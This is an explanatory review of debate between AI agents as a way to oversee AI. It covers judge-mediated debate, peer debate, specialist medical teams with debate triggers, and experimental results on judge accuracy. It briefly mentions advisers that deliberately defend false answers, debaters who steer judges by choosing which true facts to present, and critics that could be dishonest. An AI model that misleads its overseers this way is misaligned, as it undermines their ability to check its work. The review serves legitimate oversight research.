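# Structured debate between AI agents as an oversight mechanism: whether it improves answers, and what controls without a trigger show

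## What is a structured debate between AI agents, and how is it meant to help oversight?

A structured debate between AI agents is a procedure in which two or more agents argue over the same question, under fixed rules about who speaks when and who reads what, before someone settles on an answer. In this literature, an agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and inputs. Several agents may run on the same underlying model, so the debaters can be copies that differ only in what they have read. A round is one pass in which each agent speaks or revises once. Researchers have tried such debates on arithmetic, medical diagnosis, phishing detection, translation and other tasks. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate between agents. Many of these studies use debate only to get better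 answers, but its older purpose is oversight.

A person who asks a model for a long proof, a treatment plan or an audit must eventually accept or reject the result. If the model is better at the task than the person, the person may be unable to check the result in full. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how such a user can get grounds for a decision with limited time and attention. Asking the model to explain itself helps only partly, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

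The field calls this problem scalable oversight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write that an oversight mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. For some tasks, a program can check the output, as a proof checker does with a formal proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says debate still matters because many useful tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, and a human has to verify the work. Developers also train models on overseers' verdicts, so an overseer who approves flawed work teaches the model to produce more of it.

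### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to find flaws in the first system's work. For the easiest tasks, a human can show the machine what to do. For harder ones, the human cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip. For tasks harder still, the human needs someone to point out flaws. Since an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, someone also has to point out errors in the criticism, and repeating this process produces a debate.

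In the simplest version, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend any point the opponent chooses to attack, so the opponent only needs to find one that fails.

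Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. One agent, Alice, states how many primes lie below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. They repeat the process on that half until a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that last number is prime. For a number a thousand binary digits long, this takes about a thousand steps, while counting the primes directly would be infeasible.

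The general argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a judge H can quickly decide simple statements. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) is simple enough to decide. If one agent supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", which are problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

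Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. They note that real judges are people, who could undermine the debate in several ways. A judge may stick to their initial belief. An argument may depend on concepts the judge doesn't have, or be so long that the judge can check each step but lose track of the whole. Holland and colleagues also worry that, even when the verdict is correct, debaters can shape what else the judge takes away by choosing which true things to present and in what order.

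Later work often drops two features of the proposal. First, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments instead assign opposing answers so that the agents have something to argue about. Second, the proposal used debate as a training method. The agents would learn by playing against copies of themselves, with the judge's verdict as the reward, and after training they could answer without debating.

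Researchers usually compare judge-mediated debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer without an opponent.

### Peer debate and specialist teams

A second line of work, peer debate, began in 2023 and has no outside judge. In the version Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, several copies of one model first answer a question alone. The program then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It can repeat this for as many rounds as the user's budget allows; Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. They expected the group to converge on one answer. Many later systems settle any remaining disagreement by a vote.

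In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) proposed debate to address a problem they saw in self-reflection, the practice of asking a model to criticise and improve its own answer. They argued that once a model has become confident, it stops producing new ideas, even when it started out wrong. They therefore added a second agent instructed to disagree. The two debaters speak in a fixed order, and each sees the whole history. After every round, a judge model decides whether a solution has emerged or the debate should continue. If the debate reaches its round limit without a solution, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

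The debate that Liang and colleagues set up resembles the game of Irving and colleagues but has a different purpose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight, in which competing arguments help a judge assess answers the judge might be unable to produce or verify alone, from debate for answer generation, in which models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output. Liang and colleagues wanted better output, and their judge is part of the system that produces it.

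Medical systems have popularised another arrangement, modelled on the hospital team meeting. Agents with different specialties each assess the case, and a lead agent draws the conclusion. In *MDAgents* (2024), a moderator agent first judges how complex a case is and sends it either to one agent or to a team. In *MDTeamGPT* (2025), the specialists write their first statements without seeing each other's. A lead physician agent then sorts these statements into points of agreement, points of conflict and views held by only one specialist. From the second round on, the specialists work from that summary.

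A team of specialist agents does not have to debate. Motger and colleagues count a system as debate only if agents can put opposing arguments to each other over several rounds on the same task, which excludes agents that only pass their results up to the next level. Some teams do both, depending on the case. For example, the knee osteoarthritis system in *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (Ahadian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts a debate only in response to a signal. The trigger is the rule that determines from a signal whether a case goes to debate.

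### One question, three procedures

A puzzle from Liang and colleagues shows how the procedures differ. A small circle rolls, without slipping, around the outside of a circle with three times its radius until it returns to its starting point. How many full turns has it made? The answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels along a circle with four times the small circle's radius. The tempting answer is 3, since the large circumference is three times the small one, but that leaves out the extra turn that comes from going once around.

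In a judge-mediated debate, both agents see the puzzle, and one argues for 4 while the other argues for 3. The judge sees the puzzle, both answers and every statement. The agent arguing for 3 divides one circumference by the other. The agent arguing for 4 replies that, by the same division, a coin rolling around another of the same size would turn once, and invites the judge to try it. The judge takes two coins and finds that the moving one turns twice. This gives a judge who could not have solved the puzzle a reason to choose 4. The judge alone decides, whether or not either agent has changed its answer.

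Suppose three agents in a peer debate first work alone and arrive at 3, 3 and 4. Each then reads the other two solutions and answers again. The agents that said 3 may notice the turn they missed, or the agent that said 4 may switch to 3 because the other two disagree with it. The group votes after the last round, without anyone outside it examining the arguments.

In the specialist team, one agent might receive only the lengths and another only a record of which way a mark on the small circle points as it rolls. Without reading each other's reports, the first reports 3 and the second reports 4. A lead agent reads both reports and decides. If the system has a trigger that responds to disagreement, the lead first sends the conflict back to the specialists, and each has to answer the other from its own evidence. If both had reported 3, the trigger would not have fired and the wrong answer would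 have stood.

### What counts as an improvement

A claim that debate "helps" can refer to any of three outcomes. One is a more accurate final answer, which is the aim of peer debate. For example, the group might correctly answer 4 where a single agent would have answered 3.

Another aim of debate is to make the judge more accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one agent proposes a solution and another agrees or disagrees with it. The paper scores whether the judge correctly labels the solution as right or wrong, and the solution doesn't change. If the proposer answers 3 when the correct answer is 4, the judge succeeds by rejecting the 3, even though nobody has produced the 4. Accurate labels are useful for training or screening, but less useful to someone who needs the answer.

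The remaining outcome is a report that experts prefer. In *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of AI-written medical second opinions, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue that besides giving a diagnosis, a second opinion may identify missing information, change the order of priorities or draw attention to a risk. They therefore score reports on criteria such as factual grounding, coherence, management and safety. Ahadian and colleagues likewise asked clinicians to rate reports and say whether they approved of them. Such ratings measure qualities that a count of correct diagnoses misses. But experts may approve of a report because it reads well, and Bokov and colleagues advise measuring persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately. Evidence on one outcome needs further argument before it can be applied to the others.

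When the correct answers are known, we can count the repairs and breaks behind a change in average accuracy. A repair is a wrong answer that debate makes right, and a break is a right answer that debate makes wrong. If debate repairs r answers and breaks b among N cases, accuracy changes by (r − b)/N. Eight repairs and six breaks in a hundred cases would raise accuracy by two percentage points, the same as two repairs and no breaks. Few hospitals would regard the two systems as equivalent, because the first makes six right answers wrong.

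### What a gain could come from

Suppose a single agent answers 3 and a debate among three agents ends on 4. The argument is only one possible cause of the change. The debating agents also made more attempts at the problem, were each asked to look again and had more text to work from, and any of these might have been enough to change the answer. Bokov and colleagues point out that multi-agent versions of medical systems typically bring more generated answers, longer inputs, a supervisor or aggregator and different prompts all at once, so a better score does not show that interaction caused it.

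Researchers separate these causes with control conditions, which keep as much of the procedure as possible the same but leave out the suspected cause. To test for the effect of extra attempts, they can use self-consistency, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It samples several independent lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common final answer. The model makes at least as many attempts as the agents made in the debate, but no agent reads another's work.

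Self-revision controls for the effect of a second look by having agents reconsider their answers without seeing any message from another agent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiment around this control. Each agent starts from the same first answer in three separate conditions: it reconsiders alone, sees only which answers the others chose, or sees their answers and reasoning. If an agent changes its answer from 3 to 4 when it reconsiders alone, the same change in the debate can't be attributed to its peers. Extra text could also change an agent's answer, so Qian controls for it by replacing a peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length.

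A trigger adds another possible cause of any gain, because it also selects which cases are debated. The system may improve because it debates the right cases, or it might have done as well debating any others. The controls above cannot distinguish these explanations, since they change what happens inside a debate but not which cases are debated. A trigger-free control can, because it keeps the debate but starts it independently of the real signal.

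## How does a disagreement between specialist agents start a debate?

In knee osteoarthritis, the cartilage in the joint wears away, but patients often feel much more or much less pain than the damage on their scans would suggest. Ahadian and colleagues' system compares each patient's pain with the pain that a statistical model predicts from the state of the joint, and starts a debate between two specialist agents when the gap is large enough.

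### The numbers the agents receive

Prediction models process the patient's data before any agent writes anything. Ahadian and colleagues trained these models on 600 knees from the FNIH Osteoarthritis Biomarkers Consortium, a research cohort that followed patients for several years. One model uses a table of demographic details, measurements from X-rays and MRI scans, and biomarkers from blood and urine. Two others use the MRI and X-ray images themselves. A fourth model combines the three outputs into a structural risk, the probability that the knee will lose joint space. Joint space is the gap between the bones on an X-ray, which narrows as cartilage wears away. *OA-MAP* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system tested on the same cohort, defines structural progression as a loss of at least 0.7 millimetres within four years.

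A separate model predicts, from structural features, how much pain the patient should have now. Subtracting this prediction from the pain the patient reports gives the discordance score:

D = observed pain − expected pain

If a patient reports a pain level of 6 and the model predicts 2, D is +4. Ahadian and colleagues read a positive score as a sign that something besides joint damage may be adding to the pain, such as a sensitised nervous system, inflammation or stress. A negative score means the patient has less pain than the model predicts. They call the knee concordant when the score is close to zero.

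These models are far from precise. When only one of two knees went on to lose joint space, the best version of the system gave that knee the higher risk about 70% of the time. For worsening pain, the figure was 61%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Ahadian and colleagues acknowledge that the discordance score is less precise because pain is hard to predict.

### Two specialists and a lead

Three agents interpret the numbers. The Structuralist receives numeric structural measurements rather than images, such as the width of the joint space and the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard X-ray rating of osteoarthritis severity. It writes a summary focused on structural risk. The Physiologist receives this summary along with the patient's reported pain and physical function, and reports the expected pain and the discordance score. The Lead Consultant reads both reports, assigns the knee to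 a clinical type, or phenotype, and recommends how to manage it.

A debate starts if the discordance score passes a preset threshold or if the two specialists give conflicting interpretations. The sample dialogue that Ahadian and colleagues provide starts from a negative score, so the threshold presumably applies to the size of the score, whatever its sign. If τ is the threshold, the trigger is then:

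debate if |D| > τ, or if the specialists' interpretations conflict

Ahadian and colleagues do not state the value of τ, so a reader cannot work out the trigger rate or tell whether a given knee would have gone to debate. They say that future thresholds should draw on clinical outcomes instead of relying only on "internal residual distributions", which suggests that they chose τ by looking at the spread of the scores.

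Once a debate starts, each specialist has to justify its interpretation with numbers. For example, the Structuralist can cite the structural risk or the X-ray grade, and the Physiologist can cite the reported pain, the expected pain and the gap between them. The Lead Consultant then resolves the conflict by fixed rules, without a vote. It classifies the knee as pain-dominant if the patient reports clearly more pain than the model predicts, and as structure-dominant if the patient reports clearly less. If the reported and predicted pain roughly match, the knee is concordant, and the structural risk determines whether it is "Concordant Severe" or "Concordant Mild".

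These rules leave the debate little room to change the phenotype, because nothing the specialists say alters the score, but the specialists could still change the explanation or the advice. The agents do have some influence on the phenotype, though. When Ahadian and colleagues gave identical numbers to a single agent and to a team that did not debate, the two sometimes chose different phenotypes.

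The two conditions for starting a debate also overlap more than they seem to. The Physiologist sees the structural summary before writing its report and judges the symptoms largely by the discordance score. If the score is near zero, the Physiologist will tend to report that pain and structure match, which gives the Structuralist nothing to dispute. An error in the pain model could therefore keep both conditions from being met. In *MDTeamGPT*, by contrast, the first statements are independent, so a conflict between them is better evidence that the case is hard to read.

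In the sample dialogue, the Structuralist reports a raised X-ray grade, reduced joint space and a "relatively high" structural risk. The Physiologist replies that the patient has less pain than the structure would predict and calls the case structure-driven. The Lead Consultant agrees, and recommends monitoring the joint and preventing further damage rather than escalating pain treatment. None of the three gives any numbers for this patient, although the debate rules mainly demand numerical evidence. The specialists also don't contradict each other, since their descriptions of the joint and the pain both fit the final label. Each agent speaks once, so the dialogue shows how the system divides the work but not how an argument would expose a mistake.

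### A painless knee labelled "Concordant Severe"

Ahadian and colleagues give the structural risk, expected pain and discordance score (D) for three cases, but not the pain each patient reported. D is observed pain minus expected pain, so adding D to the expected pain gives the reported pain.

| Case | Structural risk | Expected pain | D | Observed pain (expected + D) | Phenotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
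| 9058692 | 0.79 | 4.01 | −0.01 | 4.00 | Concordant Severe |
| 9075900 | 0.91 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 | Concordant Severe |
| 9118061 | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 1.00 | Concordant Mild |

All three recovered values are whole numbers, as expected from a pain questionnaire. The first and third cases make sense because one knee has a high structural risk and some pain, and the other has a low risk and little pain.

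Case 9075900 has the highest structural risk of the three and no pain. The system labels it "Concordant Severe", the same label it gives to a knee with a pain level of 4, though a doctor might call it a clear mismatch. "Concordant" here means only that the pain model's prediction was accurate. The model predicted almost no pain for this knee and the patient reported none, so the score was near zero.

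If the model had instead predicted a pain level of 4, as it did for the other high-risk knee, D would have been −4. The same patient would then have been structure-dominant, and the case would have gone to debate under any threshold below 4. The patient in the sample dialogue also has a high structural risk and little pain, and the Lead Consultant does call that knee structure-dominant. A badly damaged but painless knee can therefore pass without debate if the pain model predicts that it won't hurt.

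This may sometimes be the right outcome. If the model has detected a feature of the joint that explains why it doesn't hurt, the specialists have nothing to resolve. But a clinician who reads "Concordant Severe" could easily assume that the patient is in severe pain. And if the prediction was accurate for a bad reason, the system has skipped the kind of case it was built to discuss.

The caption describes the list as showing both concordance and discordance, but all three cases are concordant. Their scores are so close to zero that they are unlikely to have triggered a debate. Ahadian and colleagues therefore give no worked example of a large score triggering a debate and leading to a final label.

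### Can the discordance score be trusted?

Ahadian and colleagues built the score on only 90 knees, the 15% of the cohort with no missing values in the variables they needed. Patients with complete records may differ from the rest.

With so few knees, it matters whether the model was trained on the same patients whose pain it predicted. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), a statistics paper on prediction uncertainty, explains that a model's errors on its training data are typically smaller than its errors on new cases, because the model has partly fitted the quirks of that data. To avoid this, one can leave out each case in turn, train the model on the rest and predict the missing case. Ahadian and colleagues did something similar for the progression models, splitting the knees into five parts and predicting each part with models trained on the other four. It is not clear whether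 they did the same for the pain model.

The listed scores give some reason to doubt it, since the largest miss among the three is 0.07 of a point. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) calculated the same kind of score for 20,030 people. They predicted pain on a 0–10 scale from X-ray grade, age, sex and race, and subtracted the prediction from the observed pain. They sorted the patients into three groups, with average scores of −1.33, −1.36 and +2.37. Combining the groups' averages and spreads gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the whole sample.

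Selection could explain part of the difference. If the scores in the knee study followed a bell curve and were spread as widely as those of Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, about two of the 90 knees would fall within 0.07 of zero by luck. Ahadian and colleagues may also have chosen their examples because the predictions fitted well. The predictions are harder to explain. A model with only weak evidence about pain should predict something near the average for most people. This one predicted 4.01 for one high-risk knee and 0.07 for another with an even higher risk, and was almost exactly right both times. A flexible model trained on these patients' pain levels could easily do this, as could a model with an input closely related to pain. A list of all 90 predictions, each made by a model that was not trained on that knee, would settle the matter, but three cases can't.

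If the scores did come from training data, the trigger would send more new patients to debate than the designer intended. Suppose the designer sets the threshold so that 10% of the training knees exceed it. New patients will tend to have larger prediction errors, so more than 10% of them will go to debate. Many of the extra debates will be about the model's errors rather than anything unusual in the patient.

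A weak pain model causes trouble even when the designer tests it properly. In data from Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, one group had advanced structural disease (average X-ray grade 2.87) and another had mild disease (1.69). Their average pain was nearly the same (3.98 and 3.86), and so were their discordance scores, which are observed pain minus predicted pain. The model had therefore predicted average pain of 5.31 and 5.22, almost no difference despite the large gap in joint damage and differences in age and other characteristics. When predicted pain is almost the same for everyone, the discordance score is little more than the patient's pain minus a constant. A trigger based on it would pick out people with unusually high or low pain, almost regardless of their scans.

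### Disagreement between agents' answers

The discordance score compares a patient's report with a model's prediction, and the system can calculate it before the specialists respond. Other systems detect disagreement in the agents' own answers. *MediHive* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a team of agents that choose their own specialties and answer a medical question independently. Each agent then checks what share of the team supports the most popular answer. The team debates only if that share is below a threshold, such as 0.8. The debate runs for a fixed number of cycles, in which agents challenge a colleague, defend their own view or propose a combined answer. They formally revise their answers only after the debate.

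With this rule, the size of the team affects how often it debates. One dissenter in a team of three reduces agreement to two thirds and starts a debate, but one dissenter in a team of five leaves agreement at 0.8, which is not below the threshold, so no debate starts. Like any trigger based on conflicting answers, the rule also misses shared errors, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents running on the same model with the same information may agree because they have the same biases. The knee system could in principle do better, since a large discordance score starts a debate even when both specialists agree.

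Disagreement can also prompt a human review instead of a debate. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier knee study, use it as one reason to call in a clinician. Their system has separate agents for MRI, X-ray and clinical data, each with its own prediction model. It measures disagreement as the average gap between two agents' risk scores across all pairs, counting the gap as zero when a pair predicts the same outcome. It then averages the result with two other measures, how close the predictions are to the borderline and how poorly the medical literature supports them. If this overall uncertainty exceeds 0.5, a clinician reviews the case and can correct the MRI findings.

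In the worked example, the MRI agent gave a risk of 0.758 and the clinical agent 0.552, and both predicted progression. The X-ray agent gave 0.512, just below its own cut-off, and predicted no progression. Only pairs with different predictions count towards disagreement, so the gaps are 0.246 and 0.040, and dividing their sum by the three pairs gives a disagreement score of 0.096. Combined with scores of 0.781 for borderline predictions and 0.860 for weak literature support, this gave an overall uncertainty of 0.579, so the case went to a clinician. It would have gone there even if the agents had all agreed, since setting the disagreement to zero still leaves 0.547. Disagreement alone cannot send a case to review in this system, because when three agents choose between two outcomes, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so disagreement adds at most 0.22 to the overall score.

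### Why not debate every case?

One reason to use a trigger is to save computation, because each agent in a debate has to read what the others wrote. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds, with each agent reading the reasoning of the other nine. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as having the same agents reconsider alone, and they were no more accurate. These agents had no specialist roles, so the result is weak evidence about whether specialists would benefit from debating. A short exchange between two specialists, as in the knee system, would also use far fewer tokens.

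Even a debate that uses little compute can turn right answers wrong, which Chen and colleagues attribute to agents seeking consensus. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing a single agent with the debate method of Liang and colleagues on six sets of questions. On one of them, a collection of medical exam questions called MedQA, debate raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9% but used about six times as many tokens, up from 653 per question to 4,034. It corrected 11.9% of the answers and made 6.6% wrong. On the other 81.5% of questions, it didn't change whether the answer was right. The balance was closer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where debate corrected 19.1% of the answers and made 14.0% wrong.

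On the MedQA figures, a perfect trigger would start a debate only where it would repair the answer, which would raise accuracy to 88.5%, well above what debating every question achieved. If those debates used the average number of tokens, the system would use about 1,130 tokens per question, including the single agent's first attempt. That is less than a third of what debating every question uses. But a real trigger has to choose which questions to debate without knowing which answers are wrong. A trigger that chose at random would also save tokens, but its debates would repair and break answers in the same proportion as debating every question.

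## Does debate help a judge reach the right verdict?

Debate has helped judges most reliably when the debaters could see evidence the judge could not. When everyone saw the same material, the results were mixed and depended heavily on what researchers compared debate with.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

The early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns between people and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the lines they quoted. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported an advantage for debates between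 models too, whether the judges were people or models.

Debate in this design is partly a way to get evidence to the judge. A consultant who has to defend a false answer can hide the line that refutes it from the judge, and Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing line. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the gain probably comes from finding evidence rather than testing arguments.

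*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to maths, code, logic and questions with images, where a weak judge model could see the same material as the stronger debaters. Debate beat consultancy by less on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The knee system resembles these tasks more than the hidden-story tasks. Its Lead Consultant has both specialists' reports before a debate begins, so the debate can only add evidence that the specialists left out of those reports.

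### When the adviser has to defend a false answer

In the standard form of consultancy, researchers pick the adviser's side at random, so the adviser defends a false answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is true. The speaker in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gave roughly this figure for the model judge in an earlier study. The judge's accuracy is then:

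0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

This is no better than tossing a coin. If the adviser could choose its own answer and chose correctly 75% of the time, the same gullible judge would score:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A debate that left judges 65% accurate would look like a large improvement on the first adviser and a step back from the second.

Assigning sides at random lets researchers measure equally well how judges handle right and wrong advice, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias*. It also lets them see what happens when an adviser works against the judge, a danger that oversight has to guard against. But researchers learn little from it about whether debate improves on the advice a model would ordinarily give.

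Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each judge first marked a claim as true or false. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds (debate), or a single copy argued for a side picked at random (consultancy). The judge could question the models, which had sources to cite. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

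The "+15.2% accuracy" that the abstract attributes to debate for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and sceptical judges' accuracy by 7.0.

Rahman and colleagues also break down their results by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge. The following figures combine these groups.

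| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| A consultant defending the true answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| A consultant defending the false answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

Judges who heard only the case for the truth did much better than judges who heard a debate. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy because about half of the consultants were defending falsehoods. An adviser free to choose which answer to defend would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate, assuming judges reacted to that adviser the same way.

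Among mainstream judges, debate corrected a wrong first verdict in 15.5% of sessions and consultancy in 15.4%. But debate turned a right verdict wrong in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for consultancy. Of the 52 verdicts that changed from right to wrong under consultancy, 46 came from sessions in which the consultant argued for a false answer. Debate was therefore useful as protection against a misleading adviser, but it was no better than consultancy at correcting these judges' own mistakes.

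### Advisers who choose their own answer

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to Fabien Roger, who argued in 2024 that researchers should also train the adviser to convince the judge, which would make open consultancy harder for debate to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) likewise criticises assigned consultancy as a benchmark, and proposes measuring how strongly a procedure rewards an agent for telling the truth rather than deceiving.

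Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All participants could question a chat model. When the researchers had asked the model the same questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

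These participants ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, and the study found no significant benefit from the arguments overall. Accepting all the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Reading both sides made people move less towards the model's answer in general. They were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but there was no sign that they had become better at telling when to trust it.

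The two studies also had opposite results on confidence. Both scored participants' probability estimates by their average squared error, where lower is better. Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments scored worse (0.376) than the others (0.329). Rahman and colleagues found better scores after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335). The different comparison conditions may explain this, since a consultant who argues for a falsehood can make a judge confident and wrong.

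### Is it the opposition or the extra text?

Judges in the COVID-19 debates had more to read than judges with a consultant, because two models spoke in each round instead of one. They also always saw the case for the truth, and they saw each side answer the other. Judges could be given the extra text and the case for the truth without a debate.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a control called double consultancy, in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers do not engage with each other. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the study's strongest baseline, so much of debate's benefit may come from hearing both sides. Still, the judge became more accurate as training made the debaters more skilled, and according to the 2024 talk, debate was the only procedure with a significant effect of this kind.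 However, the debates were about stories the judge could not read, so more skilled debaters may simply have chosen better quotations.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge can see everything: 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The critic could agree with the proposed solution, so neither debater had to defend a falsehood. The judge, a weaker model, labelled the solution right or wrong. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic, and with showing the judge only the problem and the solution.

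They scored the labels by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 combines how often the judge was correct when using it with the share of solutions deserving that label that the judge caught. Judges who approve everything score poorly on macro-F1. If 70% of solutions are right, such a judge is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

Debate improved on open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models:

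| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

For the first three pairs, debate reduced judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error when developers train on the labels.

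Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts from the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairs, it is still a hypothesis that these two features explain the successes, especially as each pair had both or neither.

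Elasky and colleagues ran two further tests of whether debate helps only by giving the judge more text. In a preliminary experiment on code, they added a second independent consultant, which gave the judge more to read but no criticism, and the judge still did worse than with debate. They also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. For the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The independent objection therefore seems to have made the difference, while the rebuttals added almost nothing.

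On those three pairs, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. An overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts instead of the judge's. A judge matters more when the critic might be dishonest, but this critic was free to agree with a good solution and was not told to mislead.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and models judge the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges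 chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

People who read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct (p = .028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). A separate group that questioned a consultant assigned to argue one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because the debate group started well below 50%. If some of those people had guessed badly, their scores would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

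Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The three groups gained about 10 points on average, which is probably a fairer estimate than 16. None of the five human experiments had people answer twice without reading anything, or read both cases without the replies, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of a second look and more information.

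Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but in the group that tested this, 58.4% of answers were right after the debate, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They have better evidence for combining several people's verdicts. A vote weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

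The model judges varied much more. These are the results for judges that the researchers had not instructed to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
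| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

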